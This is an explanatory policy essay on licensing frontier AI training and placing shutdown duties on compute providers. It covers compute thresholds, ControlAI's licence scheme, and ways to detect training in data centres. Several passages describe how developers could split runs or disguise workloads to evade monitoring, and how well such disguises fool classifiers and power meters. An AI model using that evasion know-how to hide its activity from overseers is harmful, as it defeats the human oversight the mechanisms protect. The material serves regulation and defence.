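# Compute provider shutdown duties and training licences for frontier AI

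## Who controls the machines a frontier model runs on

Governments could control the most capable AI systems through two legal instruments, training licences and shutdown duties for compute providers. A training licence is legal permission to train a model above a set amount of computation. A shutdown duty obliges a company to keep, test and use the ability to stop a model or the machines it runs on. Most AI rules so far apply to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some proposals would also bind compute providers, the companies that operate the data centres or cloud services. A compute provider may also be the developer. As of early December 2026, no jurisdiction appears to have such a regime in full, though there are scattered proposals, pending bills, contract terms and improvised interventions.

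### Training, inference and a little arithmetic

A model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights. In training, computers run huge amounts of data through the model and adjust the weights until its outputs improve. Developers save copies along the way, called checkpoints, so that they can resume from the last one after an interruption. Inference is the use of the trained model, for example to answer a question. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can run inference, even if they had no part in the training.

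Training and inference use much the same kind of machine. According to Sastry, Heim and colleagues' *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), most of the world's AI computing goes to inference, although a single training run needs far more than a single answer does. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's computing in 2025 was split roughly evenly between inference and R&D.

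Two units recur in the proposals. FLOP counts arithmetic operations and measures the size of a training run. FLOP/s, operations per second, measures the capacity of a facility. Dividing one by the other gives the time a run takes. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump later revoked, required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and computing clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster exactly at that limit would finish a run exactly at that limit in

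10²⁶ ÷ 10²⁰ = 10⁶ seconds, or about 11.6 days.

If each chip performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100 at a precision common in training, the cluster holds 100,000 chips. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, and at 40 per cent of full speed a run of 10²⁶ operations would take 29 days. An order to stop the training would have to take effect within that time, which gets shorter as fleets grow. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. At a full 10¹⁵ operations per second each, that many chips would perform 10²⁶ operations in about 16 hours, though no developer puts its whole fleet on one run.

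### Why regulators look to compute

Data and algorithms are also ingredients of AI, but they are easy to copy and hard to take back. Sastry and colleagues give the example of the RSA encryption algorithm, which the US government tried and failed to restrict in the 1970s. They argue that computing hardware differs because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few firms operate at several steps of its supply chain.

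Detectability has, if anything, increased since they wrote. They described AI supercomputers drawing dozens of megawatts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 1.2 gigawatts for OpenAI's planned Stargate data centre and more than 2 gigawatts for one that Meta plans in Louisiana. Buildings that large are hard to hide, but what happens inside them is much easier to conceal, because satellite pictures do not distinguish one model from another, or AI from ordinary business computing. Quantifiability is the simplest of the four, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed.

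The most important property for a shutdown is excludability, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can stop others from using it. The crude way is to unplug the network or the power, but access is more usually controlled by software. An early essay on compute governance in the magazine Asterisk gives a precedent for acting through the host. The government identified the data centres hosting Silk Road, an illicit market on the dark web, and forced them to shut it down. A government might halt a training run midway in the same way.

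Advocates of this approach acknowledge that it has gaps. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) notes that AlphaFold 2 outperformed people at predicting protein shapes after fewer than 10²³ operations of training. A dangerous specialised model trained with that little compute would fall below any threshold meant for frontier systems. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that existing thresholds count only training compute, although a developer can also make a model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each question. In Ansari's hypothetical example, a capability that would otherwise need 10²⁶ FLOP of training might need only 10²⁴. If the real saving is anywhere near that large, a licence based on the size of the training run will miss some models that a duty to be able to stop inference would cover.

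### From the chip designer to the developer

A company such as Nvidia designs the processor. A manufacturer, usually TSMC of Taiwan, makes it and packages it with fast memory. A server maker builds the chips into machines, a data-centre owner supplies the building, electricity and cooling, and a cloud operator runs the machines and rents them out, often by the chip-hour. The developer then runs its model on them.

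Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured market concentration at each step of the compute supply chain. One firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators, the specialised chips. TSMC does about 90 per cent of the advanced packaging, three companies make all the high-bandwidth memory, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Akimitsu uses the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squared market shares, which reaches 10,000 when one firm has the whole market. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Lithography scores about 10,000 and packaging 8,100, while cloud infrastructure falls below that threshold at 1,410.

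The firms with the most control over supply have the least control over a model that is already running, which is a problem for a shutdown duty.

| Party | Example | How it can stop a model | What it cannot reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip designer or manufacturer | Nvidia, TSMC | Withhold further chips | Chips already delivered |
| Server maker | Dell | Withhold further servers and parts | Servers already in use |
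| Data-centre owner | SB Energy | Cut power or cooling on site | One model among several in the same hall |
| Cloud operator | Oracle, Amazon Web Services | Close an account, disconnect machines or switch them off, mostly by remote control | Copies on another company's machines |
| Developer | OpenAI, Anthropic | End a training job, withdraw a model, block a user | Copies that others hold and run |

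If ASML stopped shipping its chipmaking machines tomorrow, existing chatbots would keep running. Some researchers want to change this by building off switches into chips, but with the hardware now in use, the practical candidates for shutting down a model are the last three parties in the table. They differ in how precisely they could target a shutdown. A data-centre owner may know little more than how much electricity a tenant uses. A cloud operator knows which customer has which machines, but not necessarily what the customer is computing.

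### Renting, owning and investing

As *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) points out, one organisation often fills several of these roles at once, and which ones it combines matters greatly for a shutdown duty.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of the hardware they use and own very little of it, according to Epoch AI. Oracle, which rents computing capacity to OpenAI, told investors and the press in November that the contract was fully funded, as Dina (2026) reported in *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*. Sometimes a separate company owns the site. OpenAI is leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. Under such an arrangement, a second company with its own staff and legal exposure can stop the model if the developer will not.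 Ordinary contract terms are a poor guide to how fast it could do so. SpaceX's prospectus, quoted by Willison (2026), describes an agreement under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity and either side may leave on 90 days' notice. That notice period is for ending a business relationship and is far too long for an emergency.

Google and Meta own their machines. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than anyone else at the end of 2025, largely in chips of its own design. Google DeepMind trains its models on Google's machines. In these cases the compute provider and the frontier developer answer to the same management, so a law that puts a duty on each would rely on one company to carry out both. SpaceX both uses its own machines and rents them out. In May 2026 it was training its Grok 5 model at its Colossus II data centre while renting capacity to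 Anthropic there and at the older Colossus. Cutting power to the whole of Colossus II could have stopped both SpaceX's training run and Anthropic's work there.

Some cloud companies have a stake in the developers they supply. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), drawing on Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Amazon, Google and Microsoft all rent computing to Anthropic, have invested in it, compete with it and buy its models. The prospectus warns that these suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". A regulator relying on them to shut down a model would have to account for their conflicting motives, since a shutdown would hurt a rival but also their own investment. Microsoft also resells OpenAI's models, hosting them on its own account. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has taken no share of the revenue from those sales, according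 to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If OpenAI switched off its own service, that would not by itself switch off Microsoft's.

Anthropic also announces in its prospectus "Anthropic Direct", under which the company will in effect set up its own data centres. Partners will secure the land and power and manage the buildings, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. A statute that defined the compute provider as the owner of the data centre, or as the seller of a cloud service, could easily miss whoever is able to shut the machines down.

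A provider duty would have to cover only a small number of companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's count, which does not capture every chip.

### Four things called "shutdown"

"Shutdown" can refer to at least four different acts. Ending a training run means killing the job on the cluster. The chips fall idle, but the last checkpoint stays in storage, and anyone with access to it can resume the run, possibly elsewhere. Ending inference means taking the running copies of a finished model off the machines, so that nobody can use it, including the developer's own staff. Cutting off users means that the developer or the cloud operator blocks an account, a country or the general public, though the model may keep working for everyone else. Powering down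 a facility stops every model in the building, along with any other systems running there, such as hospital records or payroll.

Partial power-downs can also serve routine purposes. Anthropic writes that it is investing in systems to cut its data centres' electricity use when demand on the grid peaks. For emergencies, the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) suggests that developers keep large training runs in specific data centres and set up a direct line to the cloud operator, whose staff can then physically shut down the hardware at the developer's request. That would make a shutdown faster, but a public shutdown order would still have to cover developers that refuse to make the request.

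None of the four acts deletes the weights, so stopping a model at one site achieves little if copies exist elsewhere. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) says that shutting down AI systems is relatively straightforward while they remain in data centres, but much harder once they have spread to devices such as personal computers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) adds that models could be trained or run across a peer-to-peer network, with no obvious place to intervene. The same paper notes that openly published weights are less of a problem than they seem, because running a large model for many users still takes specialised chips, typically in centralised clusters.

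### Licences, reporting duties and emergency powers

A licence, such as a driving licence, is permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids. It comes with conditions, and the authority that granted it can suspend or revoke it if the holder breaks them. Under AI licensing, a company would need permission before it used computing power above some threshold. The campaign group ControlAI proposes separate licences for training, computing facilities and applications. Heim and colleagues think control in advance is justifiable where the harm could be too large for any company to compensate for afterwards. Sastry and colleagues cite critics who argue that licensing would shut out competitors, centralise power and invite the biggest firms to capture the regulator.

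Suspending a licence changes what is lawful, but the chips keep running until somebody stops them. This is the practical reason for attaching a shutdown duty to a licence.

A reporting duty is weaker than a licence requirement. The company must tell the authority what it is doing but may go ahead without waiting for an answer, as was the case under Executive Order 14110. The EU AI Act, which is in force, goes further by attaching extra obligations to models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but it does not make developers apply for a training licence. An emergency power lets an authority order a stop because of a danger, whether or not the company holds a licence or has broken any rule. This power needs its own legal basis, which a law that only requires reports does not provide.

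*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that in the United States, state AI statutes impose duties to report, assess or disclose, and Congress has enacted no stopping regime. Executive Order 14,409, from June 2026, says that its provisions on frontier models authorise no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". About a week after President Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used an export-control directive, an instrument designed for another purpose, to order Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Perez reviewed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements about stopping in seven. None of the seven fully settles how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must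 preserve, or when the system may start again.

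## ControlAI's plan for training, compute and application licences

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at general tasks, for at least 20 years. Phase 0 covers national laws and institutions that countries could set up immediately. Phase 1 adds international bodies to keep those laws from collapsing under rivalry between states, and Phase 2 is a research programme for powerful AI that stays under human control. The licences are part of Phase 0 and support bans on four kinds of AI: AI that improves other AIs, AI that can break out of its environment, AI without predictable limits on what it will do, and AI above human level at general tasks.

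Alongside the licences, Phase 0 would require cloud companies to check who their customers are and set up shutdown mechanisms, so that the compute provider, the developer or both could stop a model when called on in an emergency. To enforce this, a national regulator could halt a training run or an entire project, revoke licences permanently, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction off its assets.

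ControlAI later condensed the licensing part into a few pages for lawmakers in *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief with separate American and British versions. ControlAI's *Response to Office of Science and Technology Policy RFI* (2025), sent to the White House that March, repeats most of it. No government has adopted the scheme.

### Three licences and a board

| Licence | Who needs it | Threshold | Main conditions |
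|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers | A training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Detailed plans for reducing risk, including shutdown procedures |
| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres | Capacity above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | Hardware tracking and know-your-customer checks |
| Application | Developers building on a licensed model | None | Modified models must still meet the safety rules |

The training threshold matches the EU AI Act's, but under ControlAI's plan a developer would need permission before starting. The shutdown procedures are for systems that pose "unacceptable levels of risk". In the general version of the brief, the whole plan must match what leading companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit.

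ControlAI's stated aim for the compute licence is to keep large-scale computing power out of unregulated AI development. Hardware tracking would also help authorities carry out a shutdown. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* notes that authorities have to know where the chips are before they can inspect them or switch them off.

The application licence covers what happens to a model after training. In the American version, ControlAI would have applicants declare their intended purposes and economic sectors. Approval would be automatic for an application that closely resembles a licensed one and adds no significant capability.

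ControlAI proposes building the regulator from an existing body in each country. In Britain, the AI Security Institute, which now has an advisory role, would become a statutory regulator under the science department. In the United States, the equivalent institute would leave the Commerce Department and become an independent agency. The president would nominate its commissioners and the Senate would confirm them, with the seats split roughly evenly between the parties.

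An AI Safety Board (in some versions an AI Security Board) would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of models or applications. The American texts describe a board of experts that consults industry, the intelligence agencies and the Defense Department. They do not explain how the board relates to the commissioners, so it is unclear whether the commissioners could overrule a shutdown order. ControlAI also sets no deadline for obeying an order and no procedure for appealing it or restarting afterwards.

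Only the training licence includes shutdown procedures. The compute licence requires tracking and customer checks but no tested means of stopping a customer's job, although *A Narrow Path* had proposed shutdown mechanisms for cloud companies as well. If a developer refused the board's order to stop a model, the cloud operator would know who the customer was and which machines to disconnect. It could probably disconnect them, but it might never have tried this on a cluster of that size.

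The gap is wider for smaller models. ControlAI wants the regulator to enforce the four prohibitions on models below the compute thresholds too, and to be able to delete any system that breaks them. But a developer below 10²⁵ FLOP has no training licence, and so no approved shutdown procedure. If that developer refused an order to delete a system, the compute provider might be the only company able to carry it out, and its licence would not have required it to prepare. Making shutdown procedures a condition of both licences would close the gap. ControlAI has since moved in that direction by backing a British amendment, described in its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, that would let a minister order data centres to shut down in an emergency.

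### A hundred chips

At 10¹⁵ operations per second for each H100, a capacity of 10¹⁷ FLOP/s comes to 100 chips, which fit into thirteen ordinary eight-chip servers. A facility of that size, running at full speed without a break, would reach the training threshold in

10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds, or about 3.2 years.

At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, a facility at ControlAI's threshold would need almost eight years to reach the training threshold. A facility at the threshold in Executive Order 14110 would have reached the order's training threshold in 11.6 days at full speed. ControlAI's training threshold is a tenth of the order's, and its facility threshold is a thousandth.

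A hundred chips is a small installation by industry standards. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was about 17,000 times larger. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay from July 2026, prices an H100 at $40,000, which would make the chips at the threshold worth about $4 million. A well-funded university or a mid-sized company could cross the threshold without training anything near the frontier. ControlAI also doesn't specify which numerical precision to use when counting operations. An H100 does 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as the 16-bit arithmetic assumed here, so an 8-bit count would lower the limit to 50 chips.

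There is still a good reason to set the limit that low. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, study developers who split up their computing to stay under a legal threshold, as money launderers split up bank deposits. They put a typical frontier training run at about 100 days and assume that no developer will want to spend more than about 18 months on one. They think an evader who needs three years or more is no longer much of a threat, because the rest of the field will have moved on. By that test ControlAI's limit is about right, since a single facility just below it would need more than three years to finish a training run, and an evader would have to use several facilities to finish sooner.

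### Splitting a run

The simplest way to split a training run is over time. Suppose a run needs 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 per cent over the training threshold. The developer does the first quarter on one company's cloud, saves a checkpoint, copies it to a second company's cloud and continues there, then repeats this with a third and a fourth. Each provider has a compute licence and has checked its customer, but it sees only a job of 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, well under the threshold, so it has no reason to ask for a training licence. Seferis and Fist regard this as the most economical form of evasion because the technical work hardly changes.

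A run can also be split across sites. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days at 40 per cent of full speed takes about 2,900 H100s. Thirty sites with 99 chips each would be enough, and none would need a compute licence. But in ordinary training, the copies of the model at different sites have to exchange updates about as large as the model itself after almost every step, and that traffic is hard to hide.

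Seferis and Fist propose pooling records to address both problems. Providers would report any sizeable job that might be training, either to one another or to a central body. The central body would then add up each customer's jobs over every possible period, combining jobs that ran one after another and jobs that ran at the same time while exchanging a lot of data. If the total or the average speed passed a limit, an inspector would investigate. Disguising the jobs would not help a developer much, because adding fake activity to a training run does not reduce the computation it needs.

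The reporting threshold has to be far below the licensing threshold, or training runs split into smaller jobs will go unreported. For a legal limit of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest recording jobs from 10²⁴, a hundredth of the limit. The same ratio under ControlAI's scheme would give a reporting threshold of 10²³ FLOP, which the smallest licensed facility would reach in 11.6 days at full speed.

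The two licences would therefore need a common register. A training licence would have to list every site the developer intended to use, and a compute provider would have to check for a valid licence before starting a large job and record any checkpoint the job started from. Sastry and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for deployment, in which a developer must hand over audit results before the cloud company grants access to large-scale computing, and can lose that access if it breaks the rules. ControlAI's plan would require customer checks but does not describe a shared register. Without one, a shutdown order might reach one cloud company while the latest checkpoint was already being transferred to another.

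A register would still leave gaps. Seferis and Fist's method starts from one customer's jobs, so a developer renting through front companies would escape it unless the customer checks revealed the common owner. A company like Google, which trains on its own machines, would be checking itself. Seferis and Fist also assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can handle frontier training, whereas ControlAI's low threshold would bring in many small facilities. That would leave evaders fewer unlicensed sites to use but give the regulator many more records to reconcile. The thirty sites of 99 chips would still be outside the system unless hardware tracking extended to sites that need no licence.

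Seferis and Fist concede one technical failure case, which is training across sites that hardly need to communicate. They cite experiments from 2023 and 2024 that cut the traffic about 500-fold, though only for models of up to a billion parameters on four servers of eight chips each. They think even a thousandfold cut would leave a visible pattern in a frontier run. They are less confident about models built from "experts" that a developer could train almost independently and join at the end.

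### Who should hold the switch

A compute provider or developer that must decide for itself whether to shut down a frontier model may wait too long, because a shutdown would cost it money. One suggested response to *A Narrow Path* is to give the regulator control over shutdowns and let companies sue for damages if it shuts down a model needlessly.

The worry about incentives is sound. Sastry and colleagues make a related argument that a cloud company profits from giving too many customers access to computing. They would have regulators make the rules and cloud companies enforce them. In ControlAI's brief, the board likewise gives the order and the companies carry it out.

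ControlAI's *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, which seems to be an earlier piece, goes further and argues that companies and governments should each have kill switches. These would be sets of procedures more than physical devices. An engineer who notices a serious problem in another company's system may need hours or days to reach somebody there and persuade them to act. A regulator with evidence of an imminent emergency might have to stop several companies at once, and ControlAI says there is no infrastructure for that. The group proposes regular drills, such as shutting down all advanced AI services for five minutes every six months, with penalties for companies that do not take part.

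Such a drill would show whether companies can take their models offline and bring them back. It would show less about training runs, unless it covered those too, and nothing about whether a company would obey an order that might last for weeks.

A regulator that "holds the switch" might only be able to order a shutdown, or it might be able to cut off the machines itself. A reluctant company can delay obeying an order, and the remedy is a short deadline with heavy penalties. To cut off the machines itself, the regulator would need either remote access to every large data centre or chips that stop working without its approval. Hackers would be tempted to target either, and a mistake by the regulator could shut down services unrelated to the emergency.

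Making the regulator liable for damages would discourage frivolous orders, but it might also make the regulator hesitate as long as the company would have, which the change was supposed to prevent. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month under their agreement, so one mistaken day of shutdown would waste about $41 million in rent, in addition to any lost sales. A compensation fund separate from the regulator's own budget would probably work better. The law could also divide the responsibility by letting the board order a stop and requiring companies to act on their own when they see the danger first. It could protect companies that do so in good faith from lawsuits by customers.

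### What a training threshold misses

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024) reports that scholars, AI companies and governments have all supported training-compute thresholds. They appeal mainly because a developer can estimate training compute before a run begins, when nobody can yet test what the model can do. But *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) cites the researcher Sara Hooker, who doubts that training compute is a good proxy for risk and warns that any fixed number may quickly go out of date.

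The arithmetic supports Hooker. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the computation needed to train a given model falls to about a third each year. At that rate, it would have fallen by a factor of nine in the two years since *A Narrow Path* appeared. A model that took 10²⁵ FLOP in late 2024 would now take about 1.1 × 10²⁴, and a facility just under ControlAI's compute threshold could train it in about 129 days at full speed instead of 3.2 years. On these figures, the facility limit no longer works as intended against a model of that level, and the training limit would not apply to it.

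Leahy and Alfour, of ControlAI, accept the general point in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, concluding that existing data centres will be able to run more and more powerful models even if no new ones are built. They compare the estimated $43,000 it originally took to train GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with about $73 for an equivalent model today. Some of that drop comes from cheaper hardware, so the comparison overstates the gain from better algorithms.

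Developers also improve models after the main training run. They fine-tune them on specialised data, let them compute for longer on each question, or use a large model's answers to train a smaller one (distillation). Aguirre (2023) would have developers register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and would account for part of this later improvement by adding the computation spent on fine-tuning and distillation to a model's total. The total for a small model distilled from a large one would then include some of the large model's computation. Applying this rule requires knowing which models a model was derived from, which is another reason to keep shared records.

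Under ControlAI's scheme, the board could lower the thresholds as methods improved. The application licence would catch a developer who enhanced a licensed model, though perhaps not one who only ran it for longer on each task. The compute licence does not distinguish between training and inference, so a facility running a model heavily would need a licence even if it never trained one. That would help somewhat with the problem Ansari raises, provided the compute licence came with a shutdown duty.

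The prohibitions are supposed to catch whatever gets past the thresholds, but they are hard to apply. *A Narrow Path* would forbid AI systems a major role in AI research while allowing trivial help such as correcting typos. *Note 1*, a critique written days after the plan appeared, argues that much programming falls between the two, as when an assistant drafts a function and a person edits it, and that any workable boundary would be either far too strict or too weak to matter. The objection is stronger now, because Leahy and Alfour themselves write that developers use AI for a majority of software tasks. A strict reading of the ban would be a poor basis for an emergency power, since it would give the board grounds to shut down practically any frontier developer.

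Another approach is to license companies instead of models. Any developer that spent more than a certain amount on AI research would need a licence covering all its work, including small models and systems that it only used internally. Developers would gain less by keeping a run just under a threshold, and one set of shutdown procedures could apply to everything the company did. But a small firm that made a breakthrough cheaply would not need a licence. A company licence would also do little to help a cloud operator work out which of a customer's thousands of jobs to stop. For that, the regulator would still want a record of each large run, so company licences seem better as a supplement to training licences than as a replacement.

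### Concentrated power

ControlAI's American proposal gives some support to critics who expect the largest firms to capture a licensing regulator. It suggests funding the agency with fees from the companies it regulates, as the US Food and Drug Administration does, and argues that this would align incentives and speed up decisions. But only a few companies train models above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the agency drew much of its income from them, shutting one down would cut its own budget. Funding the agency from general taxation would avoid this but would leave it more exposed to pressure from politicians.

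The low compute threshold also raises a concern about small owners, because tracking hardware and vetting customers costs a company with 100 chips far more, relative to its size, than it costs Amazon. A lighter licence for small facilities would keep most of the benefit if it still required them to report large jobs and comply with shutdown orders. Ordinary people would face almost no burden. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends a different plan, points out that phones and laptops do not contain chips of this kind, and that wiring together hundreds of weaker chips is a very inefficient substitute.

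That does not address the risk that the state itself would misuse the power. A board able to stop any large model could stop one for political reasons, for example because the model gave unwelcome answers before an election. Staggered terms and a balance between the parties would offer some protection, but a right of appeal to a court would offer more. The appeal would have to come after the shutdown, because a hearing beforehand could take longer than the emergency.

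*A Narrow Path* also assumes that the regulator can be independent of politicians, and its plan is meant to work internationally. Such independence is unlikely in China, where regulators answer to the Party and the central government. China's civil nuclear industry may be a better model. International inspectors visit Chinese nuclear sites and work alongside domestic agencies that sit within Party-led ministries. A similar shutdown agreement would work only if outsiders could check that the machines had stopped.

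### From licensing to prohibition

ControlAI's campaign has since shifted from licensing towards an outright ban on superintelligence. Its *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit developing superintelligence in Britain, monitor and restrict its "precursors", and commit the country to seeking an international agreement. The *UK ASI Security Bill* defines a superintelligent system as one that "can cause serious damage to the security of the United Kingdom" through its ability to subvert or get around human authorities. This definition avoids a compute threshold that would go out of date, but a cloud operator cannot measure such an ability from its equipment, as it can chip-hours.

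Leahy and Alfour class computing power as a precursor to superintelligence. They want countries to ban superintelligence on their own if necessary, but to restrict precursors through international agreements that take effect only once enough countries have joined. They oppose a unilateral American ban on new data centres because they see it as a form of disarmament. A compute licence is much milder than a ban, but they do not say whether a country should introduce such a licence on its own.

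Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present the British bill on 8 September 2026. It is a private member's bill, and these rarely become law, as Out-Law News explained. The government will not support it but is "exploring" narrower measures on national security risks, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*.

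## What a cloud provider can see and how it would stop a model

A shutdown order to a cloud company is of little use unless the company can work out which machines the order covers. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what providers know about their customers' computing and proposes four roles for them. As securers, providers protect model weights and other secrets from theft. As record keepers, they hold data on who used which machines and for how long. As verifiers, they check what customers tell them, for example that a customer who claims to be running a finished model is not training a new one. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off customers who break the rules.

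Governments already rely on private companies to enforce rules. Airlines must check passengers' identities and turn some of them away, and banks must keep records and act against illicit transfers. Cloud providers already do much of what a shutdown duty would require, because they need records for billing and controls to keep out abusive customers. Heim and colleagues rate both record keeping and cutting off an account as "highly feasible". But they found that a provider could not stop one particular model without looking at the customer's code or data, though some technical work might change that. This is a serious gap because a shutdown order is likely to name a model.

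Providers' role as enforcers also needs a legal basis. According to Heim and colleagues, the US government had no explicit authority in 2024 to require a provider to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might do harm later, and its existing powers did not cover models developed domestically. They suggest linking a new power to developer licences, with an appeals procedure, and perhaps licensing providers too. Where the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, Heim and colleagues would add whistleblower schemes and outside inspections.

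### What shows without reading the data

Without opening the customer's files, a cloud provider can tell roughly how much computation a job uses and what kind of work it is.

The amount is easier, because providers bill by the chip-hour. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 30 days and runs them at 40 per cent of full speed has a budget of

10⁴ chips × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds × 0.4 ≈ 10²⁵ FLOP,

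just enough for one run at ControlAI's training threshold. The customer might equally have spent it on a dozen smaller runs, or on answering users' questions. Billing data therefore give an upper limit for any single job, and the provider needs other signals to tell what happened beneath that limit. Heim and colleagues list several.

| Signal | What it suggests | Do providers collect it? | How hard it is to disguise |
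|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips and how they are networked | The largest job the customer could run | Yes, to set up the order | Very hard or impossible |
| Hours of use | An upper limit on computation | Yes, for billing | Very hard or impossible |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps training or inference | Some do | Possible, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same job | Some do | Possible, perhaps at a substantial cost |
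| Activity of each chip's cores and memory | A closer estimate of computation and type of work | Some do | Possible, probably with slower performance |
| Code, data and settings | Exactly what the job is | No | Depends on tools still in development |

In 2024 Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would occupy tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant load, exchange data between its servers in regular patterns, and have little traffic with the outside internet. Inference, by contrast, has a steady flow of requests and answers. Staff at six commercial providers told them that companies often already collect such measurements to make their services run better.

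These patterns change as training methods change. Developers now do a good deal of training by reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many answers and learns from how they are graded. Much of that computation is technically inference, even though its purpose is training, so a provider relying on patterns from 2024 could easily misclassify it.

### Telling training from inference

Heim and colleagues cite classifiers (programs that sort jobs into types) that recognised AI jobs with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. They thought even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high in practice, because of the possible consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. The researchers who built the classifiers had also mostly run the jobs themselves, on a few kinds of hardware.

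Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, collected once-a-second readings of power, temperature, memory use and similar quantities that Nvidia chips report anyway, from 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier distinguished training from other workloads with 98.2 per cent accuracy, and it was almost as accurate with five seconds of readings as with thirty.

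That is impressive, but the errors add up on a large cloud. The classifier caught 98.9 per cent of training jobs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of the others. If 100 of a provider's 10,000 running jobs were training, it would catch about 99 of them but also flag about 300 of the other jobs, so about three in four flags would be wrong. The provider could demand stronger evidence before flagging a job, but it would then miss more training jobs. Either way, a flag is a good reason to ask the customer about the job, but it is too weak to justify cutting them off automatically.

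Rahman and Tajdari then tried to fool their own classifier over five rounds, using 20 families of disguise. Some padded training with idle time, and others mixed it with inference or imitated cryptocurrency mining. Average accuracy was above 90 per cent on kinds of disguise that were new to the classifier, but it fell to between 43 and 87 per cent on the hardest cases. At 43 per cent, the classifier misses most training jobs. The pooled records that Seferis and Fist propose depend on each provider recognising training on its own machines, so a disguise that works at one provider weakens the whole system.

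Their method also assumes that nobody can falsify the readings. A customer who controls only its own software cannot do so, but a company that owns its machines might. One answer is to measure from outside the chip. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which a probe recorded the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 ten million times a second. From five-second recordings, a detector separated training, inference and other computing with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. After the experimenters hardened the detector against attempts to disguise training, it caught at least 99 per cent of training under three of the four disguises they tried.

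Nobody is likely to fit such a probe to every chip in a data centre. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) ask in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* whether one slow meter on the building's supply would be enough. In ordinary large-scale training, all the chips compute together and then exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls regularly. In their simulations, a meter taking two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate.

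The best disguise Kimpson and colleagues found was to vary the amount of work in each step wildly, which hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. Over a full day, the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of such runs. In small training experiments, an operator using this disguise also needed 93 to 267 per cent more computation to reach the same result. Kimpson and colleagues had no measurements from a real facility, and they warn that other work with a similar rhythm would also set off the detector.

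*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the precision of the arithmetic is unlikely to separate training from inference reliably, because developers have trained large models at low precision. Watching memory for changes to the weights might work, since training changes them constantly and inference does not. The paper estimated that a usable version of this method was less than three years away. It also advised allowing for the possibility that a single actor is coordinating all of a cloud's many customers.

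### Knowing the customer

A provider can partly make up for uncertain signals by knowing who its customers are. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow this idea from banking. Above a threshold, initially the computation used to train models like GPT-4, a provider would verify the company's registration, its directors and its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately control it). The customer would say in general terms what the computing was for. The provider would then watch for changes, such as usage that began to look like training when the customer had said it would run a model, and report high-risk cases to the government.

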